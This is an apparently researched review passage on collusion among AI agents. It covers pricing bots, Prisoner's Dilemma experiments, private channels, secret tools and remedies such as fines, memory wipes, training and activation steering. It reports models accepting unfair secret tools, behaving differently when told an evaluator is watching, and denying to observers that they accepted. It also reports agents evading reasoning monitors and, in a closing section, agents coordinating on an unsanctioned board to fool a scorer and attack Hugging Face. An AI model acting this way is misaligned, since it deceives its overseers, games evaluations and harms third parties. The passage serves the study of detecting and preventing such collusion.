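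The best-known experiments use Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. A Q-learning seller keeps a table of estimated values for each price it could charge in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table after seeing its profit. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that two such sellers, able to see each other's past prices, can learn to charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude. If an experimenter forces one seller to cut its price, the other typically cuts too, and both then return to the high price. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found the same pattern with the same market and learning rule.

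Some economists doubt that this behaviour is a real threat of punishment. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, Epivent and Lambin found that the algorithms also punish price rises, even when they have learned to charge less than the competitive price. Sellers that fell back into a routine after any disturbance would behave in much the same way. Other critics blame the high prices on algorithms that explore too little. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that Q-learning sellers stopped colluding when they were trained outside the environment in which they operated.

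Q-learning is also slow to produce collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that sellers cannot learn to collude while their rivals are still trying prices at random, because a rival that prices at random never punishes a price cut. The paper also tests a more advanced learning method, with which sellers learn to collude much faster in some runs.

Language models may not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices in a similar market and charged more than the competitive price without any instruction to collude. They did so even when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. With different wording, they charged even more and made almost as much profit as a monopolist would.

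Fish and colleagues also tested whether the threat of retaliation, which a trigger strategy relies on, kept the models from cutting prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they reran games from chosen points and compared the new prices with the original ones. The results suggest that the models avoided price cuts partly because they expected a price war. These experiments varied the wording of the instructions, but not observation, speed or code transparency.

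### What the sellers can see

Conjeaud and colleagues varied what Q-learning sellers could see and whether they updated their prices at the same time. In one version, the sellers couldn't see each other's prices and had no memory of past situations, but they still reached high prices if they always updated together. When both charge a low price, both earn little, so they tend to switch to the high price at the same time and learn that it earns more. High prices almost disappeared when the sellers updated at separate times, because a seller that raises its price first faces a rival still charging the low price and soon lowers its own again.

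This kind of coordination involves no threat and no knowledge of the other seller. If a company retrained two review agents on the same schedule, they might similarly drift into approving each other's modules. Hiding their verdicts from each other would not prevent this, but retraining them at different times might.

In the other versions, sellers could respond to their rival's prices. Sellers that saw the rival's current price colluded strongly even when they never updated together. Sellers that saw only the average price since their own last update colluded when they updated together, but hardly at all otherwise. An average hides when a rival cut its price and by how much, which makes punishment harder to learn. This agrees with Kandori's result that better information helps colluders when the timing of decisions stays the same. But a Q-learner may also fail to find a collusive equilibrium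 that exists, so the experiment does not show that more capable agents would fail to collude.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing a rival's past prices affects the prices set by AI sellers, which ran on a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The competitive price was $1.47, and two sellers acting as a monopolist would have charged $1.92. Two sellers that could see each other's past prices settled at $1.80 on average, 22 per cent above the competitive price. When one of them could no longer see its rival's prices, the average fell to $1.58, 7 per cent above the competitive price.

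The paper's theoretical model predicts a fall. If B notices a deviation with probability ρ, the threshold that A's discount factor must reach in the review case becomes

1 / (1 + 2ρ).

This is one third if B always notices, two thirds if B notices a quarter of the time, and 1 if B never notices. Prices in the experiment fell, but not to the competitive level, perhaps because the seller without price data could still see its own sales, which drop when a rival undercuts it. The firms in Green and Porter's model faced a similar problem because they had to infer cheating from the market price.

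Keppo and colleagues also varied patience by telling each seller what discount factor to use. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 produced the 22 per cent markup, and two with a discount factor of 0 charged the competitive price. A pair with one of each charged about 10 per cent above the competitive price. If the high prices had come from poor arithmetic, the stated discount factor should have made little difference. This suggests that the models took future rounds into account, although they may have been imitating textbook accounts of competition rather than working out the consequences.

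Patient sellers needed an average of 195 rounds to meet the test for stable prices, which required 100 rounds of similar prices. By comparison, each Q-learning seller in the simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues made a million updates.

Larger groups found it harder to coordinate, but the paper's figures exaggerate the decline because they compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers. Groups of three, four and five patient sellers charged 36, 11 and 3 per cent more than that two-seller competitive price. But the competitive price falls as sellers join. The paper's demand formula gives about $1.31 for five sellers, so the $1.51 they charged was around 15 per cent above the competitive price. Three sellers charged $2.00, the price a monopolist controlling all three products would charge.

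### How fast the agents can react

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) varied the reaction lag directly in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, which they describe as the first study of delay with language-model agents. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 played a one-minute Prisoner's Dilemma and could switch between cooperating and defecting every second. Each agent received a reward of 3 when both cooperated and 1 when both defected, while a lone defector received 5 and its partner nothing. Each switch took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents knew about the delay, and their only goal was to maximize their own reward.

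Both models cooperated most with no delay and substantially less with delays of 5 or 10 seconds, as the theory predicts. After one agent defected, its partner did not retaliate immediately. The agent concluded that its partner was patient and wanted to keep cooperating, and it defected again.

However, cooperation partly recovered at delays of 15 and 20 seconds. Friedman and Oprea's formula for people does not predict this recovery. With these payoffs, the formula gives 71 per cent cooperation at a delay of 5 seconds, 41 per cent at 10 seconds and none at 20.

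Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to how the agents retaliated. The agents often copied their partner's last move, so a single defection could set off a chain of defections. Long delays limited these chains. A simple simulated agent produced the same pattern. It usually copied its partner, and when it didn't, it defected more often the longer the delay was.

The short game probably exaggerates the recovery. The researchers measured cooperation over the last 20 seconds. Because choices took effect after a 20-second delay, that cooperation depended on choices the agents made between seconds 20 and 40, when each could see only what its partner had chosen in the first 20 seconds. In a longer game, chains of retaliation would have more time to develop.

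The result for short delays is more relevant to A and B, and it supports the claim that faster reactions help agents sustain cooperation. But the study ran only ten games for each delay and instructed all the agents to behave as highly agreeable personalities. It also had no overseer and did not test noisy observation, where theory predicts that speed can hurt colluders. No published experiment appears to have varied reaction speed among AI agents whose cooperation would have defeated an overseer's purpose.

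### Agents that read each other's strategies

Early programs made little use of each other's code. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), entrants wrote programs that received their opponent's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The three most successful programs ignored the code and played at random.

Language models can understand such programs much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 88 per cent of the time. It was still right 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their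 labels.

The researchers then had pairs of agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code and played ten rounds. The agents then saw the results and each other's programs and wrote new ones, and this process ran for ten generations. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players moved around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gained 1 point by taking a coin of its own colour and lost 2 points if its opponent took a coin of that colour.

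Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three objectives: maximize their own payoff, maximize it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or maximize it using deception where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs.

| Objective | What the programs mostly did |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Mixed attempts to exploit the opponent with defences against exploitation |
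| Own payoff without deception | Defended themselves, sometimes copied the opponent's logic, and rarely attempted exploitation |
| Own payoff with deception | Attempted exploitation most often, and were the only ones to use feints at all frequently |

Feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead the opponent, were common only when the researchers had asked for deception. The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. To see which objective would spread, the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring types became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that maximized their own payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mix.

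Agents could read each other's code in every game, so the study cannot show how much this transparency contributed to cooperation. The agents' behaviour suggests that it soon mattered less. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first generation. Later programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were simpler and relied on the opponent's past moves, much as tit for tat does. Agents that meet repeatedly and see each other's actions may therefore have little need to read code while they play. They still studied each other's programs between generations, and about nine in ten later programs showed some response to the opponent's previous one.

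Glass used a one-shot game, with strategies described in ordinary language instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads a short document describing the recipient's strategy, then either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. Nine strategies played one another in both roles, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 determined what each document implied in each case.

Strategies that shared conditionally did best. Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. A strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and one that always took everything came last with 40.4. Two other models agreed with more than 96 per cent of Claude's decisions, so the ranking does not depend much on which model interprets the documents.

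When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each copy does whatever the other would do, so sharing and taking are both consistent with its text. By contrast, Löb's theorem determines the outcome for two copies of DUPOC. The model chose sharing for Mirror, partly because it treated Mirror as a cooperative strategy. Language models that read each other's instructions might therefore reach a cooperative equilibrium even when logic alone doesn't determine the choice.

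Players also gave up little by sharing in this game. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Over a pair of encounters, mutual sharing is then worth 6.87 points, mutual taking 4.11, and taking from a partner that shares 7.55. If the players met repeatedly, a discount factor of about 0.2 would be enough to sustain sharing, compared with one third in the review case. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would create no gain for the pair.

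Even strategies meant to discourage taking could end up taking from each other. One did not share with players that were generous to takers, because such generosity makes taking profitable. Another, called Chivalry, did not share with any player that would take from an unconditionally generous one. These two took everything from each other, although both would have shared with an ordinary conditional cooperator such as Mirror. Agents that could read each other's strategies might likewise fail to collude if they disagreed about whom to punish.

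The tournament provides less evidence about how agents would behave in practice. The strategies were fixed in advance, every document honestly described what its strategy would do, and transparency did not vary. The rules also banned secret handshakes, in which strategies recognise allies by an arbitrary mark in the text. This excluded anything like CliqueBot, the simplest program for colluding with copies of itself.

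### When agents get a private channel

The experiments described so far involved competitors, and their cooperation did not go against an overseer's instructions. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that were supposed to work together to schedule meetings, divide up software tasks or arrange patient transfers between hospitals. The agents exchanged messages for several rounds before each made its choices. Every task had a joint reward that the whole group was meant to maximize.

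A subgroup colludes if its choices lower this joint reward by at least a set amount from what it would have been without collusion. The researchers also calculated how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The subgroup's advantage is the average of this figure for agents outside it minus the average for agents inside it, so averages of 0.3 and 0.1 give an advantage of 0.2. Separately, a language model read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

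The main experiment gave two agents a channel that the others could not read, without suggesting that they use it to collude. The researchers compared 19 models with and without the channel, then repeated the comparison with agents instructed to maximize their own combined reward.

| | No prompt to collude | Prompt to maximize the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage from the channel | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
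| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have some tendency to collude without a prompt, but 11 of 19 is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The effect of the prompt is much clearer, because 15 or more would rise by chance only about 1% of the time.

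It is also doubtful whether the unprompted behaviour was collusion in the sense used here, because the group's overall performance hardly suffered. In one private message, an agent claimed a high-priority task that suited its skills and suggested that its partner choose another to avoid duplicating work. A manager would probably welcome such a message. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. Testing a second channel that everyone could read would have helped.

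Agents that planned in their messages to collude often made choices that did not further the plan. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper". Sometimes the agents lacked the power to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims when told to favour themselves. Pairs made up only of hospital departments had fewer useful choices and often failed.

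Other colluders had a private channel in which to agree on a plan, but they still had trouble choosing one that they could both carry out. Some pairs tried to persuade the rest of the group by claiming authority or offering favours, but then both agents went for the same attractive task. In the worst cases, this nearly tripled the gap between their rewards and the best possible ones.

Some pairs showed the opposite pattern, gaining an advantage although their messages looked harmless. This is more worrying for an overseer, because one that read the messages without checking the results would miss such cases. Across the 19 models, the two measures were only weakly related.

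The study varied private communication but not reaction speed or code transparency. Each agent made its choices only once, after the discussion had ended, so no agent could punish a partner for breaking an agreement. The results therefore show whether agents will coordinate when they can talk in private, but not whether they could sustain an arrangement that each was tempted to leave.

### When agents can refuse

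Agents given a private channel they did not ask for may use it simply because it is there. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents decide whether they wanted one. The agents played a four-player game, either Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, or Cleanup, in which players collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a shared river. One agent was offered a secret channel or secret strategic hints. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became available only if the partner agreed.

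The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. A neutral version described the same private access without calling it unfair. The table gives the percentage of offers each model accepted, with the twelve models from the main study listed above four newer ones.

| Model | Channel, unfair wording | Hints, unfair wording | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
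|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, four LLaMA 3 and 3.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 58 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

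Ten of the original twelve models accepted nearly every offer despite the warning. The newer models refused more often, but all of them accepted the channel when it was not described as unfair. Their refusals seem to depend more on the description than on what the channel does, which matters because an agent proposing collusion would have no reason to describe its proposal as unfair.

The models' goals also affected their answers. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, but it still always accepted the channel. Explicitly mentioning ethical concerns cut acceptance to 16 per cent or less for most of the larger models, though Mixtral-8×7B still accepted the hints about half the time when the offer also warned of penalties.

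GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but only 3 per cent of the offers led to an alliance. It chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time, and Claude always refused. GPT-4.1 would have formed more alliances if it could have predicted its partner's answer, and any agent that wants to propose collusion faces the same problem.

The alliances that did form were effective. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this with four small models. In Liar's Bar, players can challenge the previous player's claim about the cards they played. After allies gained the private channel, their challenge rate fell from 98 to 31 per cent, and their average score per game rose from 10 to 32 points. About three quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other, and about four fifths revealed the sender's cards. In Cleanup, the scores of players outside the alliance almost stopped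 rising.

The channel gave the allies better information about each other, so these games varied observation in a broad sense, but not how fast the allies could react or whether they could read each other's code. The victims were other players rather than an overseer, and bluffing is part of Liar's Bar. The standard offer also came from the game's designer, which could make the tool look permitted. When the researchers left the designer out of the offer, most models answered as before, but GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell to 52 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100 per cent to zero.

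Zeng and Rudzicz also told the newer models either that an outside evaluator could inspect their decision or that it could not. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hints 36 per cent of the time when told the evaluator could see its choice, and 68 per cent when told it could not. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, whether or not the evaluator could see its decision. Its behaviour in a test it recognised could therefore mislead an overseer.

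The researchers then asked models that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 cases, the model denied it, and in 65 of those it also kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the model had been told that the observer could see only its public report and not the record of its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it then, but it often denied accepting fair tools too, so its answers may reflect a general reaction to being questioned. The two OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools but not fair ones. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting either kind.

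## Experiments on what breaks up coordination among AI agents

An overseer that finds its agents colluding could stop rewarding them for it, fine them, replace one of them, erase their memories or fix whatever made the rule hard to follow. Researchers tested all of these remedies on language-model agents in 2026. None of the experiments varied reaction speed or code transparency, so they do not show whether either would help agents resist the remedies.

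### Ending the reward or adding a penalty

Cahyono used the game described earlier. Its rule requires a complete log before agents accept each other's work, but the log is always too long to send, and agents usually earn more by accepting the work without it. New agents reject such work at first, then learn from their rewards to accept it.

Cahyono let each pair play until there had been two episodes in which both agents accepted. He then saved the pair's history and resumed play from it several times, with one change each time. This let him test every measure on the same 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

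| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, past messages removed | 0% | 100% | 45% |
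| Reward stops, private reflections removed | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts removed | 26% | 99% | 100% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Removing the reward did not end the collusion, even when the agents received a notice that rewards had stopped and the rule still applied. The notice may have reduced collusion somewhat in GPT-6-Luna, but the drop was not statistically significant.

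The unexplained penalty applied to every acceptance without the complete log, and it did not reliably reduce collusion either. Continuing to collude is less irrational than it looks. Each right verdict earns both agents 10 points. If their work is correct 87 per cent of the time, as in Luo and colleagues' version, mutual acceptance earns each agent an average of 7.4 points per episode after the penalty, and mutual rejection earns each 2.6. An agent that rejects while its peer accepts earns 10, and the peer earns 0. The penalty therefore makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which agents can sustain mutual acceptance if their discount factor is at least 2.6/7.4, or about 0.35. A penalty above 14.8 points would have made mutual acceptance worth less than mutual rejection.

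The audit message imposed the same penalty but named the violation. It cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion to 19 per cent, so the explanation affected this model far more than the penalty did. The other two models mostly kept colluding. The type of task also mattered. In a small trial with five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases instead of checking code, the notice that rewards had stopped nearly ended collusion.

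These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is in general, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes.

### Replacing a partner

Cahyono replaced one colluder with a fresh agent of the same model by wiping its memory. If the reward had stopped, the new agent never accepted, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining colluder still accepted in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna colluder that it had a new partner made no difference.

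If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Collusion re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When Cahyono replaced both agents, it re-formed in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again within five episodes, whether or not one agent kept its memory.

Collusion still re-formed in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model, at a pace that depended largely on how readily a fresh instance of that model accepts collusion. Keppo and colleagues tested a sharper mismatch by having a Q-learning seller compete with a language model. Prices stayed near the competitive level, and the pair did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds. They attribute this to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the language model's cooperative pricing.

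Sellers have to respond to each other to keep prices high, but an agent in Cahyono's game gains by accepting no matter what its peer does. Rotating reviewers can break up pairs that trade favours, but it would do much less against agents when each has learned separately that accepting benefits it.

### Wiping memory, and what it says about equilibrium

Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair, but erasing only part of them often did not. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding without its past messages, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part was erased. After losing their messages, Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, compared with 11 of 50 for pairs that had drifted into collusion.

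These results are hard to explain if collusion is purely an equilibrium. Once the rewards stop, agents earn nothing whichever verdict they give. Every combination of verdicts is then an equilibrium, so the payoffs cannot explain why experienced agents accept and fresh ones reject.

The remaining colluders often kept accepting the work of newcomers that rejected theirs every time, though they had no reward to gain or retaliation to fear. Equilibrium strategies can depend on history, as trigger strategies do, but an agent following a trigger strategy would have stopped accepting once its partner rejected.

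A trial with five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents suggests that collusion lasted only while the agents could remember being rewarded. Cahyono stopped the reward and limited the agents' memory to their last five episodes. They then colluded in 24 per cent of the first five episodes and none of the next five, while pairs with full memories colluded in 72 per cent of both. The agents seem to have learned that a summary is good enough, rather than to have kept up a bargain.

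Repetition alone does not explain it either. Cahyono took agents that had mostly rejected until then and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. The agents accepted almost every time from the first episode under the new rule.

Slowing agents' reactions weakens collusion that depends on the threat of retaliation, but it would not affect coordination between agents that are not deterring each other. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that two sellers charging high prices form a cartel only if each would respond to the other's price cut with cuts that make it unprofitable. By that standard, Cahyono's pairs might not be colluding, even though the overseer's check still failed.

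### Repairing the task

Cahyono also removed the agents' reason for breaking the rule by telling them that complete logs could now be sent. He then planted faults in one agent's work for three episodes. The other agent accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none with DeepSeek and 2 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. The change worked immediately, and nobody had to detect the collusion first.

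The colluders had apparently never been trying to approve bad work. Further tests of GPT-6-Luna support this. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, colluders never lied to protect their partner, even though telling the truth lost the partner 10 points. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, they accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

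A and B in the review case, by contrast, gain by letting each other's faults pass, so the company could not stop them by making its rule easier to follow. Agents may also ignore a rule that is easy to follow. In one version of the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the log could be sent from the start, yet the model Qwen3.6-27B accepted without a complete log in 47.5 per cent of its verdicts. The figure was still 35 per cent under a looser check that ignored formatting differences.

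### Fines and rewards in other settings

Penalties have worked better on sellers. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra had two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 rounds. Sellers whose instructions stressed profitability averaged 0.57 on a price index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Garra then deducted damages from their profits that increased with the size and duration of the overcharge. The index fell to 0.08, although the sellers saw only their reduced profits, not the formula.

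Discretionary fines did much less in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). The researchers added a "warden", an agent that could fine the sellers but had instructions to do so as little as possible. The warden and the sellers ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. With two sellers, a similar index based on profits fell from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. With three sellers, the index rose from 0.15 to 0.31.

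The warden's fines took around 3 to 5 per cent of profits, and Garra's damages took about 5 per cent late in the game, so the size of the penalties probably doesn't explain the difference. Garra's damages followed a fixed rule that tied them to overcharging, so a seller could avoid them by lowering its price. But the two experiments also used different models, and Garra ran each condition only seven times.

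Garra's most effective measure was adding a third seller that set its price at random around the two-seller competitive price. The index fell to −0.37, below the competitive level for the three-seller market. This does not show that the third seller broke up any coordination, because an extra seller also takes customers from the other two.

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for informing. Each agent paid a deposit before starting work. The first colluder to make a valid report received the others' deposits, much as Spagnolo proposed for cartels. An informant had to stake a second deposit, which it lost if its report was false.

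All the agents colluded when there was no deposit. With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding entirely at a deposit of 1,000 points, ten times the pay for a task. DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded 63 per cent of the time at that level and needed a deposit of 2,000 to stop. When the models' answers were more random, it took a larger deposit to stop the collusion.

Liu and colleagues also tested the scheme with parts removed. Removing informants' anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 from 63 to 85 per cent. Removing the reward raised GPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 from 53 to 67 per cent, and DeepSeek began to collude again at very high deposits, reaching 53 per cent at 4,000. The researchers conclude that punishment alone cannot reliably deter collusion. Firms in the Stockholm and Rome experiment used fines to punish disloyal partners,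 and DeepSeek might have responded to a large deposit as a similar threat, but nobody tested this explanation.

The scheme also changed how agents talked in a trial with two robot arms and a small robot car. Without it, one arm offered the car a share of its profits for blocking the other, and the car started an auction between the two arms. Under the scheme, the agents said they would not collude, and several offered to inform on others.

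These results fit the theory that a one-off reward can break up collusion that fines leave intact. However, the scheme depends on an honest manager that can verify reports by watching whether the accused agents do what the report predicted. The paper also reports that the system's performance recovered fully once a colluder informed, but the researchers had decided in advance that one would, so this result doesn't show how often agents would inform.

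### Warnings, revisions and vetoes

An overseer can also try to change behaviour just by saying it is watching. In Garra's experiment, a warning that the market was monitored lowered the index from 0.57 to 0.24, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs.

*Collusion Risks* tested such notices in more detail. The researchers told sellers that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both. They combined each notice with one of three instructions: to maximize profit, to maximize profit with an added hint that cooperating with the competitor is profitable, or to collude outright. The table shows the profit index, averaged over 20 runs.

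| Instruction | No notice | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Hint that cooperation pays | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Collude | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Most of the differences are within the margins of error. The exception is the rise from 0.32 to 0.62 when the researchers hinted at cooperation and said they were monitoring the sellers' thoughts. A rise this large would be unlikely to occur by chance, even among nine comparisons. But it disappeared when the notice also mentioned behaviour, so it is hard to say what caused it.

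The model was also small enough to misunderstand simple instructions. When told to avoid collusion, it raised its average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and its profits fell, so it was pricing badly rather than competing. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction, and its index fell from 0.20 to 0.00.

Monitoring the sellers' written reasoning would not have revealed the rise. Another copy of the model read it and estimated how likely the sellers were to be colluding. Its average estimate was 35.8 per cent without the notice and 35.9 per cent with it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, similarly conclude from nine models that an overseer cannot rely on reading agents' reasoning alone. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, while the model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still charged more than the competitive price.

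Stronger oversight intervenes in each decision. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of oversight in a market with two sellers: logging prices without intervening, asking a seller to revise its price once, and vetoing prices. Vetoes lowered prices more than requests for revision on average, but the best measure depended on the model. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 below it. GPT-5.4 mini stayed above the competitive price under every measure.

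The sellers' private notes help explain the difference. GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's price cap as a firm limit and stayed just below it, while DeepSeek treated it as a target to exceed. Claude's notes presented the cap as something it had discovered about the market. An overseer could not have learned this reliably from the notes alone or from the sellers' public explanations. The clearest source was a simple flag that sellers used to disclose their strategy, but it was also unreliable. Because the models responded differently, a company that tested vetoes on one model might be wrong about how they would work on the next.

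### Training agents to follow the rule

Luo and colleagues trained the agents rather than changing the game. Choosing a more capable model would not have helped. Among ten models that played the same game, collusion rates ranged from 14 to 85 per cent of episodes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82 per cent.

The obvious approach is to train agents on whether their verdicts turn out to be right, with an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose that a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and that accepting faulty work costs a further λ points. If the peer's work is correct with probability p, blind acceptance still pays better unless λ is at least

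(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The required penalty is about 11 when the peer is right 87 per cent of the time and 196 when it is right 99 per cent of the time, so it rises as the agents get better at their tasks.

Luo and colleagues avoided this by rewarding agents for basing their verdicts on evidence. In training, agents lost 1 point for accepting work without the complete log, even if the work was correct, and lost nothing for rejecting it. With the log, they gained 1 point for a right verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. The agents never saw these scores. They still received the game's usual feedback, which marked them wrong whenever they followed the rule and rejected correct work.

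The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it on ten new sequences of ten episodes.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Individual verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved correctly | 87.0% | 86.5% |

Where the log could be sent, the trained model accepted 92.3 per cent of the time after the complete log arrived, almost as often as before training, so it had not learned to reject everything. The researchers also had to reward the agents for solving their tasks to keep them good at their own work. A third of the way through training, agents without this reward solved 80.8 per cent of their tasks, compared with 86.7 per cent for agents with it, and colluded three times as often.

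Training made the agents less likely to relax their rule after feedback that a rejection was wrong. When told this, the untrained model wrote a private note relaxing the rule 78 per cent of the time, and it usually accepted in the next episode. The trained model wrote such notes 32 per cent of the time and acted on only 9 per cent of them.

The effect persisted with a reworded rule and different message limits. It also persisted when a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, which matters because Cahyono's newcomers soon learned to collude. The trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, even though its partner did so in 69 per cent. Since collusion in this game needs both agents, an overseer might only have to train one agent in each pair.

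Luo and colleagues' training and Cahyono's penalty both punished agents for accepting without the log. The penalty gave the agents one more piece of feedback to weigh against their memories of being rewarded, while training changed how they responded to those memories. With training, the overseer also doesn't have to catch colluders while they work, as fines require, or erase the useful things agents have learned, as a full memory wipe does.

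*Collusion Risks* changed an agent's behaviour without retraining it. The paper compared the model's internal activity in rounds that led to more collusion with its activity in rounds that led to less, then shifted the activity towards the less collusive pattern as the model reasoned. The profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.01. Shifting the activity the other way raised the index to 0.78, so anyone able to alter a model like this could also make it collude.

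Both methods work only if the overseer can measure what it wants. Luo and colleagues could check automatically whether a log had arrived, and the pricing researchers knew the exact competitive price. A company that wanted A and B to report faults would first need another way to find those faults, at least during training. Luo and colleagues' game also gave the agents no reason to punish a partner for following the rule. No one has yet tested whether trained agents would keep following it when their partners could retaliate.

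## What OpenAI's agents did on unsanctioned message boards in 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI made their own private channel, whereas in the experiments researchers had given or offered agents one. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must retrieve a secret answer by exploiting a specified flaw in a program. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a message board that one agent had started, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how OpenAI would score their answers.

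These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The case fits the definition of collusion used here, because the agents were trying to pass while OpenAI wanted to know what each could do alone. It is harder to call it joint resistance, since the agents often planned how to fool the automated scorer but rarely considered how to hide from people, and nobody was trying to correct them at the time.

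### What the investigators could see

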